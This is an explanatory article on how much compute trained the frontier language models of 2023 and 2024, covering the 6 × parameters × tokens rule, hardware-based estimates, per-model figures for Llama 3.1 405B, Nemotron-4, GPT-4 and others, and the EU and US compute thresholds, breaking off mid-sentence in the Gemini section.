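# How much compute trained the frontier language models of 2023 and 2024, and why the estimates bunch near 10^25 FLOP

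## What is training compute, and how much is 10^25 FLOP?

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point, in the format computers use for them. Training a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes so many of these operations that people write the totals as powers of ten. 10^25 FLOP is ten trillion trillion operations.

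Public estimates put the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and about a dozen similar models of 2023 and 2024 at roughly 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Most of the developers published no number, so outsiders worked out most of the estimates from second-hand reports, known hardware and test scores. Judging whether the models really used such similar amounts, and why they might have, requires knowing what counts as training compute.

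People often confuse FLOP, an amount of computation, with FLOP/s, the number of operations per second. Many authors write "FLOPs" or "FLOPS" for either, and only the context shows which they mean.

### What happens in a training run

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, has about 175 billion. Before training, software splits the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass, the model takes in a stretch of text and predicts the next token. In the backward pass, the training software compares the prediction with the token that actually followed and calculates, for each parameter, what small change would have improved the result. It then makes those changes and moves on to more text. Recent models train on trillions of tokens.

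The arithmetic is fairly easy to count. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. The backward pass costs about twice as much. That gives six operations per parameter per token, and a widely used rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 174.6 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The formula ignores attention, the part of the model that relates the tokens of a text to one another, but in models like GPT-3 attention typically accounts for less than a tenth of the total compute.

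The formula as it stands applies to a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, so only some of its parameters are active for that token. *Estimation*, the methods guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, counts only the active parameters. Training a mixture-of-experts model with 1 trillion parameters, 200 billion of them active, on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, whereas a dense model of the same total size would need 6 × 10^25. Both designs were in use in this period. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that Meta chose a dense design because training would be more stable.

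The same paper divides a model's development into two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. In post-training, the developer tunes it to follow instructions, give the kind of answers people prefer, and do better at particular tasks such as coding.

### What the total includes and leaves out

Organizations differ on what they count as training compute. Meta's published figure for Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, covers pretraining. Epoch AI records fine-tuning, the further training of an already pretrained model, in a separate column of its database. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell companies to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which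 is training material produced by an AI model. If a company generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 for training, the compute for all 100 counts, unless the data are publicly accessible. But when a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger "parent" model, a technique known as distillation, the guidelines exempt the compute used to train the parent. The same model can therefore have more than one defensible total, and the gap depends on how much compute its developer used outside pretraining.

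All of these totals leave out most of the research done before the final training run, which produces the released model. To choose the mix of web pages, code and mathematics for Llama 3, for example, Meta trained several small models on each candidate mix and used them to predict how a large model would perform on it. It then trained a larger model on the most promising mix as a check. The European Commission likewise leaves out experiments that help only by teaching people something, as well as safety testing and other evaluations. A figure of 10^25 FLOP therefore covers only one model's training, and its developer may use many times more compute in total.

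### Accelerators, peak rates and utilisation

Developers train these models on accelerators, chips that perform very large numbers of multiplications and additions at once. Nvidia's A100 and H100 and Google's TPUv4 were among the main accelerators in this period. A cluster is a group of accelerators, often many thousands, connected by a network fast enough for them to train one model together.

Each accelerator has a peak rate, which is the most operations it can perform per second. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), an article from the chip-industry analysts SemiAnalysis, gives the peak of 100,000 H100s as 99 × 10^18 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. One H100 therefore peaks at just under 10^15, or a thousand trillion, operations per second. An A100, from the previous generation, peaks at about a third of that by the article's figures.

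A chip's peak speed depends on the number format. BF16 stores each number in 16 bits and FP8 in 8. The shorter numbers are less precise, but an H100 can process twice as many of them per second. Epoch AI and the European Commission both count every operation equally, whatever its precision. An outsider who estimates training compute from only the number of chips and the length of the run can therefore assume the wrong format and be off by nearly a factor of two.

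No large training run reaches its chips' peak rate, because chips wait for data from memory or from one another, components fail, and the software repeats some calculations. Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that remains after these losses. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical for large runs. Patel and Nishball reported that laboratories training models of about a trillion parameters on H100s reached up to 40 per cent with 16-bit numbers and 35 per cent with FP8.

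These quantities provide a second way to estimate training compute, from the hardware:

training compute = number of accelerators × seconds of use × peak rate × utilisation

Epoch AI illustrates the method with ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model from 2020. OpenAI disclosed that training one version, iGPT-L, took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one V100, an older Nvidia chip. The number format and utilisation were unknown, so Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak is 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and 30 per cent utilisation. This gave an estimate of 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Because the method needs assumptions like these, Epoch AI prefers to calculate compute from parameters and tokens when a developer has disclosed both. When there is too little information for either method, it uses benchmark imputation, which estimates a model's compute by comparing its scores on standard tests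 with those of models whose compute is known.

The margins of error vary accordingly. The European Commission expects a company's estimate for its own model to be accurate to within 30 per cent. Epoch AI gives each of its estimates one of three confidence labels. "Confident" allows for an error of a factor of three in either direction, "Likely" a factor of ten, and "Speculative" a factor of about thirty.

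### The scale of 10^25 FLOP

At 40 per cent utilisation with 16-bit numbers, one H100 GPU performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second. It would need 2.5 × 10^10 seconds, or about 800 years, to perform 10^25 operations. With 8-bit numbers (FP8) at 35 per cent utilisation, it would need more than 450 years. If all eight billion people on Earth did one calculation per second without a break, they would finish in about 40 million years.

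10^25 FLOP is about 32 times the training compute of GPT-3, which OpenAI presented less than three years before it released GPT-4. The table shows how long H100s would take to reach each total, again assuming 16-bit numbers and 40 per cent utilisation.

| Training compute | One H100 | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3) | 25 years | 22 hours | 2 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 800 years | 29 days | 3 days |
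| 10^26 FLOP | 8,000 years | 292 days | 29 days |

The right-hand column is optimistic because larger clusters fail more often, which lowers utilisation. Even so, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would take about a month to perform 10^25 FLOP and most of a year to perform 10^26.

### Why 10^25 became a reference line

The EU's AI Act also uses 10^25 FLOP as a threshold. A general-purpose model "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds that figure, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026. The Act classes models with those capabilities as posing "systemic risk", and their developers must notify the Commission and report serious incidents, among other duties. The Act does not prohibit models from exceeding the threshold. Because the threshold only creates a presumption, a company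 can argue that its model does not belong in the category. The Commission can also place a model there that used less compute.

According to the Act's preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, legislators regarded training compute as one of several rough indicators of what a model can do. They called the threshold "initial" and expected it to change with better algorithms and hardware. The aim was "to capture the most advanced models", according to the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers. The threshold described the frontier reasonably well at the time. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), an April survey for Epoch AI, put the leading edge at 10^25 FLOP or more and found few models there. Legislators chose the threshold with the leading models in view, so estimates for those models would naturally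 lie close to it.

The threshold has stayed in place as the frontier has advanced. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite requests from experts and EU governments. The obligations have applied since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

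The United States set its threshold ten times higher. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, in the Federal Register (2023), required companies to report to the government on any model that took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" to train. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Both thresholds were to apply until the Department of Commerce defined its own criteria. The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, equal to about 100,000 H100s using 16-bit numbers or half as many using FP8. No publicly known model had reached 10^26 when the order appeared. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025.

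### Early statements of the clustering claim

In June 2024, Patel and Nishball largely agreed with the common complaint that AI had stopped improving after GPT-4, but said this was because nobody had yet managed to put much more compute into a single model. They described every model released since GPT-4 as "roughly GPT-4 level (~2e25 FLOP of training compute)", or about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Gemini Ultra, Nvidia's Nemotron 340B and Llama 3 405B, which Meta released the following month, had similar or even greater compute, they wrote, but inferior architecture had kept them from surpassing GPT-4. By their account, OpenAI had obtained more computing power since GPT-4 but had used it mostly for smaller models that were cheaper to run.

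It also ran against the trend. Two months earlier, Rahman and colleagues had calculated that the largest models would pass 10^26 FLOP during 2024 if training compute kept growing fourfold each year. At that rate, compute would grow from 2 × 10^25 FLOP at GPT-4's release in March 2023 to 10^26 in about 14 months, or by May 2024.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the scaling of AI models, put forward a looser version in December 2024, placing the models deployed in 2023 and 2024 between 2 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The lower end is an estimate for the original GPT-4, and the upper end is about five times that. Nesov based the upper end on hardware, as he thought there was probably no training cluster larger than about 30,000 H100s before 2024. A cluster of that size performs a little over 10^26 operations in four months at 40 per cent utilisation with 16-bit numbers.

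## How much compute went into the models whose makers published the details?

Meta and NVIDIA published enough about Llama 3.1 405B and Nemotron-4 340B for outsiders to recalculate their training compute either from parameter and token counts or from the hardware used. Inflection AI published a total for Inflection-2 but not the numbers behind it. The totals for GLM-4, Doubao-pro and Grok-2 are Epoch AI's estimates, which are based on less evidence.

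### Where the factor of six comes from

The rule of thumb, 6 × parameters × tokens, follows from how a model processes text. Most of its parameters sit in large grids called matrices. The software represents each token as a list of numbers and multiplies that list by one matrix after another, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter. A square matrix with 16,384 rows and columns, a typical size in Llama 3.1 405B, holds 268 million parameters and so requires 537 million FLOP per token. A forward pass through a whole model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP per token.

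The backward pass takes twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass because the software does two calculations at each matrix. It calculates how the prediction error would change with each parameter, which determines the adjustments. It also calculates how the error would change with each number that entered the matrix, which it needs to continue to the previous layer. Each calculation takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, which brings the total to 6N FLOP per token, or 6ND for D tokens. Adjusting the parameters adds almost nothing, because it happens only once per batch, and Llama's batches grew to 16 million tokens.

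Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues used this count in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) to study how models improve with size, data and compute, and it has since become the usual approximation. Researchers still differ on which parameters belong in N. A model's embedding table holds a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary, and looking up an entry requires no multiplication. Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out, whereas DeepMind's later Chinchilla study counted all parameters, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains. The choice matters little in a very large model such as Nemotron-4 340B, where embeddings make up less than 3 per cent of the parameters.

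### What the rule leaves out

Attention is the largest omission. The model compares each token with the tokens before it, and the cost depends on how much text it takes in at once, its context length, as well as on its size. From the formulas that Kaplan and colleagues give, the extra arithmetic is roughly

attention ÷ parameter arithmetic ≈ context length ÷ (12 × width)

where the width is the length of the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384 and did most of its training on sequences of 8,192 tokens, so attention adds about 4 per cent. At 131,072 tokens, the longest context it trained on, attention adds about 67 per cent.

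NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 405B 25.02 (DGXC Benchmarking)* (2025), a set of instructions for measuring how fast chips train this model, uses a fuller count of 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP per sequence of 8,192 tokens, which is 9 per cent more than 6N gives. But this count includes comparisons between each token and later tokens, which a language model ignores. It also assumes twice as many key-value heads, a component of attention, as Meta lists, which adds about 1 per cent.

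The rule also excludes repeated work. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them all takes a lot of memory, so many developers discard them and recalculate them when needed, a technique called activation checkpointing. Repeating the entire forward pass raises the work from 6N to 8N per token, a third more. Researchers normally leave this out of training compute. They also leave it out of the usual measure of utilisation, model FLOPs utilisation, so recomputation lowers that figure. Meta was able to train Llama on its 8,192-token sequences without activation checkpointing.

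For mixture-of-experts models, N must be the number of active parameters. Using the total instead would change the estimate far more than any of these corrections. *UberWeb* (2026) applies the rule to Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion on each token. Training it on 17 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters in the calculation would give 4.1 × 10^25 and place the model among the largest of 2024.

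### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta reports 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. The rule gives:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) = 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's own figure is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The match is so close that Meta probably used the same rule, in which case its figure also leaves out the compute for attention.

Long-context training and attention could together raise the total to at most about 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth above the published figure. Late in pretraining, Meta lengthened the context in six stages from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens, using about 800 billion tokens. Meta's description suggests that these were in addition to the 15.6 trillion, although it does not say so outright. If so, they add 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP by the rule. Attention adds at most 3.2 × 10^24 in the main stage, counting all token pairs, and at most 2.6 × 10^24 in the long-context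 stage, assuming every sequence was full length. The true excess is probably much smaller, because most of the long-context stage used shorter sequences and Meta blocked attention between separate documents.

The hardware formula offers a second way to the total. Meta trained the model on up to 16,384 H100s, each with a peak rate of 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s in 16-bit format. At 40 per cent utilisation:

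16,384 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 = 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s

At that rate, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP takes 5.9 million seconds, or 68 days. This proves little on its own, because engineers calculate utilisation by counting the operations the model needs, dividing by the time taken, and comparing the result with the chips' peak. Meta's utilisation of 38 to 43 per cent therefore already depends on an operation count much like 6ND. The check is informative only with a separate record of how long the chips were in use.

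Meta reports 30.84 million GPU-hours on its model card, the information sheet it released with the model. One GPU-hour is one H100 in use for one hour. The 68-day calculation gives only 26.7 million, and the difference is equivalent to another ten or eleven days on the full set of chips.

Most of that gap is probably time lost to hardware failures, maintenance and restarts. Meta reports that useful training took up more than 90 per cent of the elapsed time. At exactly 90 per cent, 26.7 million useful hours would mean 29.6 million in total. Attention and the long-context stage could easily account for the remaining 1.2 million, since the 800 billion long-context tokens alone would take about 1.4 million hours at the speed Meta reports for its longest sequences. The published figures do not show exactly how the gap divides, but they leave no large discrepancy.

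### What GPU-hours can and cannot establish

Averaged over all 30.84 million GPU-hours, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP is 35 per cent of the chips' peak throughput. An outsider who knew only the GPU-hours and assumed 40 per cent utilisation would have estimated 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 16 per cent too high. Assuming utilisation in the usual range of 30 to 50 per cent would give estimates between 3.3 × 10^25 and 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

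Estimates based on GPU-hours would have been less accurate for the smaller Llama models. Meta lists 7.0 million GPU-hours for the 70-billion-parameter version and 1.46 million for the 8-billion one. Epoch AI puts their training compute at 6.3 × 10^24 and 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies overall utilisation of 25 and 14 per cent. Assuming 40 per cent for the 8-billion model would have overestimated its compute almost threefold. Attention takes a larger share of the work in a narrow model, which explains part of the discrepancy but probably not all of it. The model card's total of 39.3 million hours covers all three models, so it is easy to mistake it for the figure for one.

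From short benchmark runs on 2,304 H100s, NVIDIA projects that training the 405-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens would take 24.8 days with 16-bit numbers or 15.7 days with FP8. At those speeds, 15.6 trillion tokens would take 21 million or 14 million GPU-hours, compared with the 31 million Meta used. NVIDIA had newer software and a much smaller cluster, and short tests avoid most failures. Still, training the same model on the same type of chip could take anywhere from 14 to 31 million GPU-hours, which supports Epoch AI's preference for counting parameters and tokens.

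### How Meta chose the size of the model

Meta set the compute budget first and then worked out how large a model to train with it. The budget fixes 6ND, so a larger model must train on fewer tokens. The best size is small enough to leave compute for sufficient training text, but large enough for the model to make full use of that text.

To find the best balance, Meta trained small models on budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP. At each budget it tried several sizes, from 40 million to 16 billion parameters across the whole experiment, and measured how well each model predicted text it had not seen. Plotted against the number of training tokens, the errors at each budget formed a U-shaped curve, and the bottom of the curve marked the best balance. Meta then fitted a formula to the lowest points:

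best number of tokens = 0.29 × C^0.53

where C is the budget in FLOP. Under this formula a tenfold increase in compute calls for about 3.4 times as many tokens and 2.9 times as many parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended something quite different in 2020, with most of the extra compute going into larger models and the number of tokens growing only as C^0.27.

Meta extrapolated to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and got an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. It chose 405 billion parameters because the curves became flatter as the budget grew, so a small departure from the best size would hardly affect performance.

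Meta extrapolated to a budget 3,800 times the largest in its experiments. The published numbers are also not quite consistent. With the coefficients as printed, the formula gives about 10.5 trillion tokens instead of 16.55 trillion, and rounding explains only part of the difference. A model that followed the printed formula would have had about 600 billion parameters, but it would have used the same 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The fit determined how Meta divided its compute between parameters and tokens, but not the total.

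### Nemotron-4 340B and Inflection-2

NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 340B on 9 trillion tokens, according to its *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). The model is dense and has 341 billion parameters including embeddings. The rule gives 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or just under half of Llama's total.

NVIDIA's report allows a better hardware check than Meta's paper because it includes the time per training step. For most of the run, 6,144 H100s took 8.0 seconds to process 2,304 sequences of 4,096 tokens each. At that pace, 7.6 trillion tokens take about 75 days. Before that, NVIDIA trained on 400 billion tokens with fewer chips, which adds about 11 days. Multiplying chips, time, peak rate and the reported utilisation of 41 to 42 per cent gives 1.69 × 10^25 FLOP for these 8 trillion tokens, against 1.64 × 10^25 by the rule. The 3 per cent difference is about what attention should add. If the last trillion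 tokens ran at the same speed, the hardware estimate for all 9 trillion is 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. As with Llama, the utilisation figure depends on NVIDIA's own operation count, so the two results are not fully independent, but they do show that its figures for tokens, chips and time are consistent.

Inflection AI's model announcement, *Inflection-2* (2023), gives a total of about 10^25 FLOP on 5,000 H100s in "fp8 mixed precision", meaning that some of the arithmetic used 8-bit numbers and some used longer ones. It omits the parameter count, token count and training time, so an outsider can test only whether the total is plausible. The run would need 33 days at 35 per cent of the chips' FP8 peak, or 58 days at 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak, and both are ordinary lengths for a training run. The company placed the model in the same compute class as Google's PaLM 2 Large. The figure covers pretraining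 only, because the company had not yet done the alignment training that would precede release.

### GLM-4, Doubao-pro and Grok-2

Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP labels all six of these estimates "high-precision", but the last three are based on a weaker kind of evidence.

GLM-4 comes from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. The list puts its January 2024 version at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, calculated from parameters and dataset size. *ChatGLM* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports a training corpus of about ten trillion tokens, so the estimate implies roughly 200 billion parameters. The paper dates from June, after an upgrade to the model's pretraining, so the January version may have trained on fewer tokens.

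Epoch AI used the same method to estimate that ByteDance's Doubao-pro took 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A dense model of 400 billion parameters would reach that total if trained on about 10.4 trillion tokens. The estimate is proportional to both numbers, so if the true parameter count were a fifth lower, the compute would be a fifth lower too.

Epoch AI estimates that Grok-2, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP to train. It based the estimate on training time, available hardware, and published material and statements from xAI and Musk. Musk's later remarks allow a rough check. Shilov, in *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*, reported his remark that pretraining Grok-3 took ten times the compute of Grok-2. Epoch AI puts Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which would make Grok-2 4.6 × 10^25, about 50% above Epoch AI's own estimate. Musk has also given the ratio as 15, which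 would make Grok-2 3.1 × 10^25. Both ratios are round numbers from a chief executive, so they are too rough to show which figure is closer.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | How the figure arises | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Stated by Meta; matches 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens × 6 | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| Grok-2 | 3.0 × 10^25 | Hardware, training time and company statements | Epoch AI |
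| Doubao-pro | 2.5 × 10^25 | Parameters and dataset size | Epoch AI |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10^25 | 341 billion parameters × 9 trillion tokens × 6 | Inputs from *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* |
| GLM-4 (January 2024) | 1.2 × 10^25 | Parameters and dataset size | Epoch AI |
| Inflection-2 | about 1 × 10^25 | Stated by the company | Inflection AI |

### The error that remains

None of the calculations from parameters and tokens includes post-training, which the European Commission would count. For Llama the omission is probably small. Meta carried out six rounds of post-training, and for many prompts it had the model generate between 10 and 30 answers and kept the best. The model card, as NVIDIA reproduces it, mentions over 25 million synthetic examples. If each was the best of 30 answers of average length, all written by the largest model, generating them would have taken about 2 ×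 10^23 FLOP, or half a per cent of pretraining, since generation needs only a forward pass at 2N FLOP per token. Training on 25 million examples of average length in all six rounds would add less than 1 per cent of pretraining. These are rough assumptions, but post-training would have to be many times larger to change the total noticeably.

Dataset size can also mislead because developers sometimes report only the size of the collection, while the D in 6ND is the number of tokens the model processes, including repeats. Training on a collection of ten trillion tokens twice takes twice the compute that the collection's size suggests. Meta and NVIDIA state how many tokens they trained on, so this uncertainty mainly affects GLM-4 and Doubao-pro.

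The remaining error in the figures for Llama and Nemotron is at most about a fifth, and nearly all of it would make them too low. Inflection-2's total, "about 10^25", is a rounded number that nobody outside the company can recalculate. It could reasonably describe anything from 0.8 to 1.4 × 10^25, so the model could have been above or below the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

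## How much compute did GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra use?

Neither OpenAI nor Google has published a parameter count, token count or training time for GPT-4 or Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The most commonly used estimates come from Epoch AI, which puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI calculated the GPT-4 figure from reports of how many chips OpenAI used and for how long. For Gemini, it had reports of chip counts but not of training time, so it combined a rough hardware estimate with one based on test scores. The GPT-4 figure is more reliable, although nearly all the evidence for it traces back to a single article.

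### The origin of the GPT-4 figure

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covers the model's test results in detail but omits its size, hardware, training compute and dataset, citing competition and "the safety implications of large-scale models". The report includes charts with training compute on the horizontal axis, but only relative to GPT-4, which is set at 1. The smaller models that OpenAI used to predict GPT-4's performance appear at small fractions of that. OpenAI gave no absolute figure for any of these smaller models, which would have been enough to calculate GPT-4's total.

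Rumours about GPT-4's design began to circulate in June 2023. George Hotz, the founder of the autonomous-driving company Comma.ai, described it as a mixture-of-experts model with eight experts of 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in all. Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the AI software PyTorch, responded, "i might have heard the same", according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023).

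SemiAnalysis published a much fuller account on 10 July. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, wrote that they had gathered their information "from many sources". They reserved the numbers for paying subscribers, but the details soon leaked on Twitter and the text-sharing site Pastebin. *GPT-4 Tokens*, a reposted copy, gives GPT-4's training compute as about 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP, using about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days at 32 to 36 per cent utilisation. It attributes part of the low utilisation to "an absurd number of failures" that forced OpenAI to restart from saved copies of the model.

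Some of this is consistent with other public evidence. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) cite OpenAI's own report that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. They date the H100's release to September 2022, so the A100 was the best Nvidia chip OpenAI could have used. In the free part of their SemiAnalysis article, Patel and Wong write that OpenAI wanted to scale up a hundredfold from GPT-3. If they meant compute, the target was 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 50% more than Epoch AI's estimate for the finished model.

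### 25,000 chips or 20,000?

An A100 has a peak rate of 312 × 10^12 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. For 25,000 of them running for 95 days, the middle of the reported range, the hardware formula gives

25,000 × (312 × 10^12) × (95 × 86,400 seconds) = 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP

at full speed. Epoch AI's 2.1 × 10^25 is 33 per cent of this, and the leaked 2.15 × 10^25 is 34 per cent. The reported hardware could not have exceeded 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP in that time even if every chip had worked perfectly. For GPT-4 to fall below 10^25 FLOP, utilisation would have had to be under 16 per cent, which is far below the usual range.

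A year later, in June 2024, Patel and Nishball gave a different chip count in SemiAnalysis. They wrote that OpenAI had used about 20,000 A100s, with a combined peak of 6.28 × 10^18 FLOP/s, but kept the run length at 90 to 100 days and the total at 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP. These figures are consistent only if utilisation was about 42 per cent. At 34 per cent, the chips would have done about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

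Either level of utilisation was possible on A100s. Cottier and colleagues cite 48 per cent for BLOOM, an open model trained on only 384 A100s, although a cluster that small is much easier to keep busy. The two accounts may also describe the same cluster. If OpenAI had 25,000 chips and on average a fifth of them were idle as spares or under repair, the 20,000 working chips at 42 per cent would do about the same work as 25,000 at 34 per cent. This is a guess that no public source confirms.

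With either chip count, training for 90 to 100 days at 30 to 50 per cent utilisation would use between 1.5 × 10^25 and 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. This range is fairly narrow, but it holds only if SemiAnalysis was right about the hardware, which the developer did not disclose.

Later papers repeat the same inputs, which can make the evidence look broader than it is. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) uses 57 million A100-hours for GPT-4, based on Epoch AI's database. That is exactly 25,000 chips for 95 days. *On the workflow, opportunities and challenges of developing foundation model in geophysics* (2025) reproduces a table with the same numbers from Alan Thompson, a consultant who tracks language models. The table also lists GPT-5 as trained in March 2024 on 50,000 H100s for 120 days, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, so at least part of the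 table was a forecast when Thompson compiled it.

### Checking against the leaked architecture

The leak also described the model itself, which makes the other method of calculation possible. According to The Decoder's summary, GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, including 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each. It sends each token through two of the experts. OpenAI trained it on about 13 trillion tokens.

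Two experts have 222 billion parameters between them. Counting only these, the rule of thumb gives

6 × (222 × 10^9) × (13 × 10^12) = 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP

This is too low, because every token also passes through parameters outside the experts, mainly those for attention. To reach the leaked total of 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP, about 276 billion parameters would have to be active on each token, which leaves 54 billion outside the experts. Adding these to the 16 experts gives 1.83 trillion parameters, which rounds to the reported 1.8 trillion. The leaked architecture, dataset and total compute are therefore consistent.

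The agreement is weak evidence, because all of these numbers come from the same document, and its writer may have calculated some of them from the others. Spreading 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP over 25,000 A100s gives a utilisation of 35 per cent for a 90-day run and 32 per cent for a 100-day run, almost exactly the range in the leaked text. Most likely, someone calculated the utilisation from a total based on parameters and tokens, as with Llama, so multiplying chips, days and utilisation just gives back that total. The hardware figures still provide some support, since a false parameter or token count could easily have implied an implausible utilisation, such as 10 or 90 per cent. But if the same person supplied both sets of numbers and invented or misremembered them, the calculation would not reveal it.

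Hotz's version gives the same total size but doesn't determine the compute. Training eight experts of 220 billion parameters each on 13 trillion tokens would take 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP if each token passed through one expert, and 3.4 × 10^25 if it passed through two, not counting any shared parameters. Although Hotz's account came out three weeks before the SemiAnalysis article, both may go back to the same people, since Chintala remarked at the time that such information was being passed around in private.

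Inflection AI, a competitor of OpenAI, provided another possible check when it stated that its Inflection-2.5 model took 40 per cent of GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI points out that, by Epoch's own estimate for GPT-4, this would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than the 10^25 that Inflection had announced for the earlier and weaker Inflection-2. If Inflection-2.5 used at least 10^25 FLOP, GPT-4 used at least 2.5 × 10^25. Inflection's staff may have known more than the public did, or they may have taken the GPT-4 figure from SemiAnalysis, as others did.

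The leak also includes details of later training that the usual total seems to leave out. To let GPT-4 read images, OpenAI added parameters and fine-tuned the model on about 2 trillion more tokens, according to The Decoder. If OpenAI trained all 276 billion active parameters during this stage, it would add about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 15 per cent, to the usual total. The addition would be smaller if OpenAI kept most of the language model fixed.

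### What Google has confirmed about Gemini 1.0 Ultra

Google disclosed a little more about its hardware than OpenAI did. Its technical report, *Gemini* (2023), states that Google trained Ultra, the largest of the first Gemini models, on "a large fleet of TPUv4 accelerators" in several data centres. The chips are grouped into SuperPods of 4,096. Within a SuperPod, the chips share the work of running one copy of the model. Each SuperPod processes different training data, and the SuperPods then combine their results over Google's network. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told the trade publication DCD that the run used multiple sites with multiple clusters at each, but would not say how many sites.

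Google kept a few blocks of 64 chips in each pod as spares. It reported that 97 per cent of the elapsed time went into useful new training steps, up from 85 per cent. Google calls this share goodput. It measures how much time a run loses to failures and restarts, while utilisation also depends on how fast the chips work when nothing has gone wrong. The high goodput makes 40 per cent utilisation more plausible for Gemini Ultra than for GPT-4, which had many failures, but does not establish that figure.

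The report gives no chip count, running time, parameter count or number of tokens. Google does say how it chose the number of tokens for its largest models, which was by the method of DeepMind's Chinchilla study. For a dense model, that study recommends roughly 20 tokens per parameter. With N parameters and 20N tokens, the rule of thumb becomes

training compute ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

A dense model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would then have about 650 billion parameters and 13 trillion training tokens, and one trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP would have about 870 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens. Both are plausible, so we can infer the ratio of tokens to parameters from the disclosure, but not the compute.

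### Chips and months

SemiAnalysis suggested that Google could have used two sets of seven pods for Ultra, or 57,344 chips in total. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Google had amassed 77,000 TPUv4s for Gemini. These numbers do not necessarily conflict, because the larger one covers the whole Gemini effort, which also produced smaller models and presumably ran many experiments. Ultra may have used only some of those chips.

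A TPUv4 has a peak rate of 275 × 10^12 FLOP/s, slightly below an A100's. At 40 per cent utilisation, 14 pods perform

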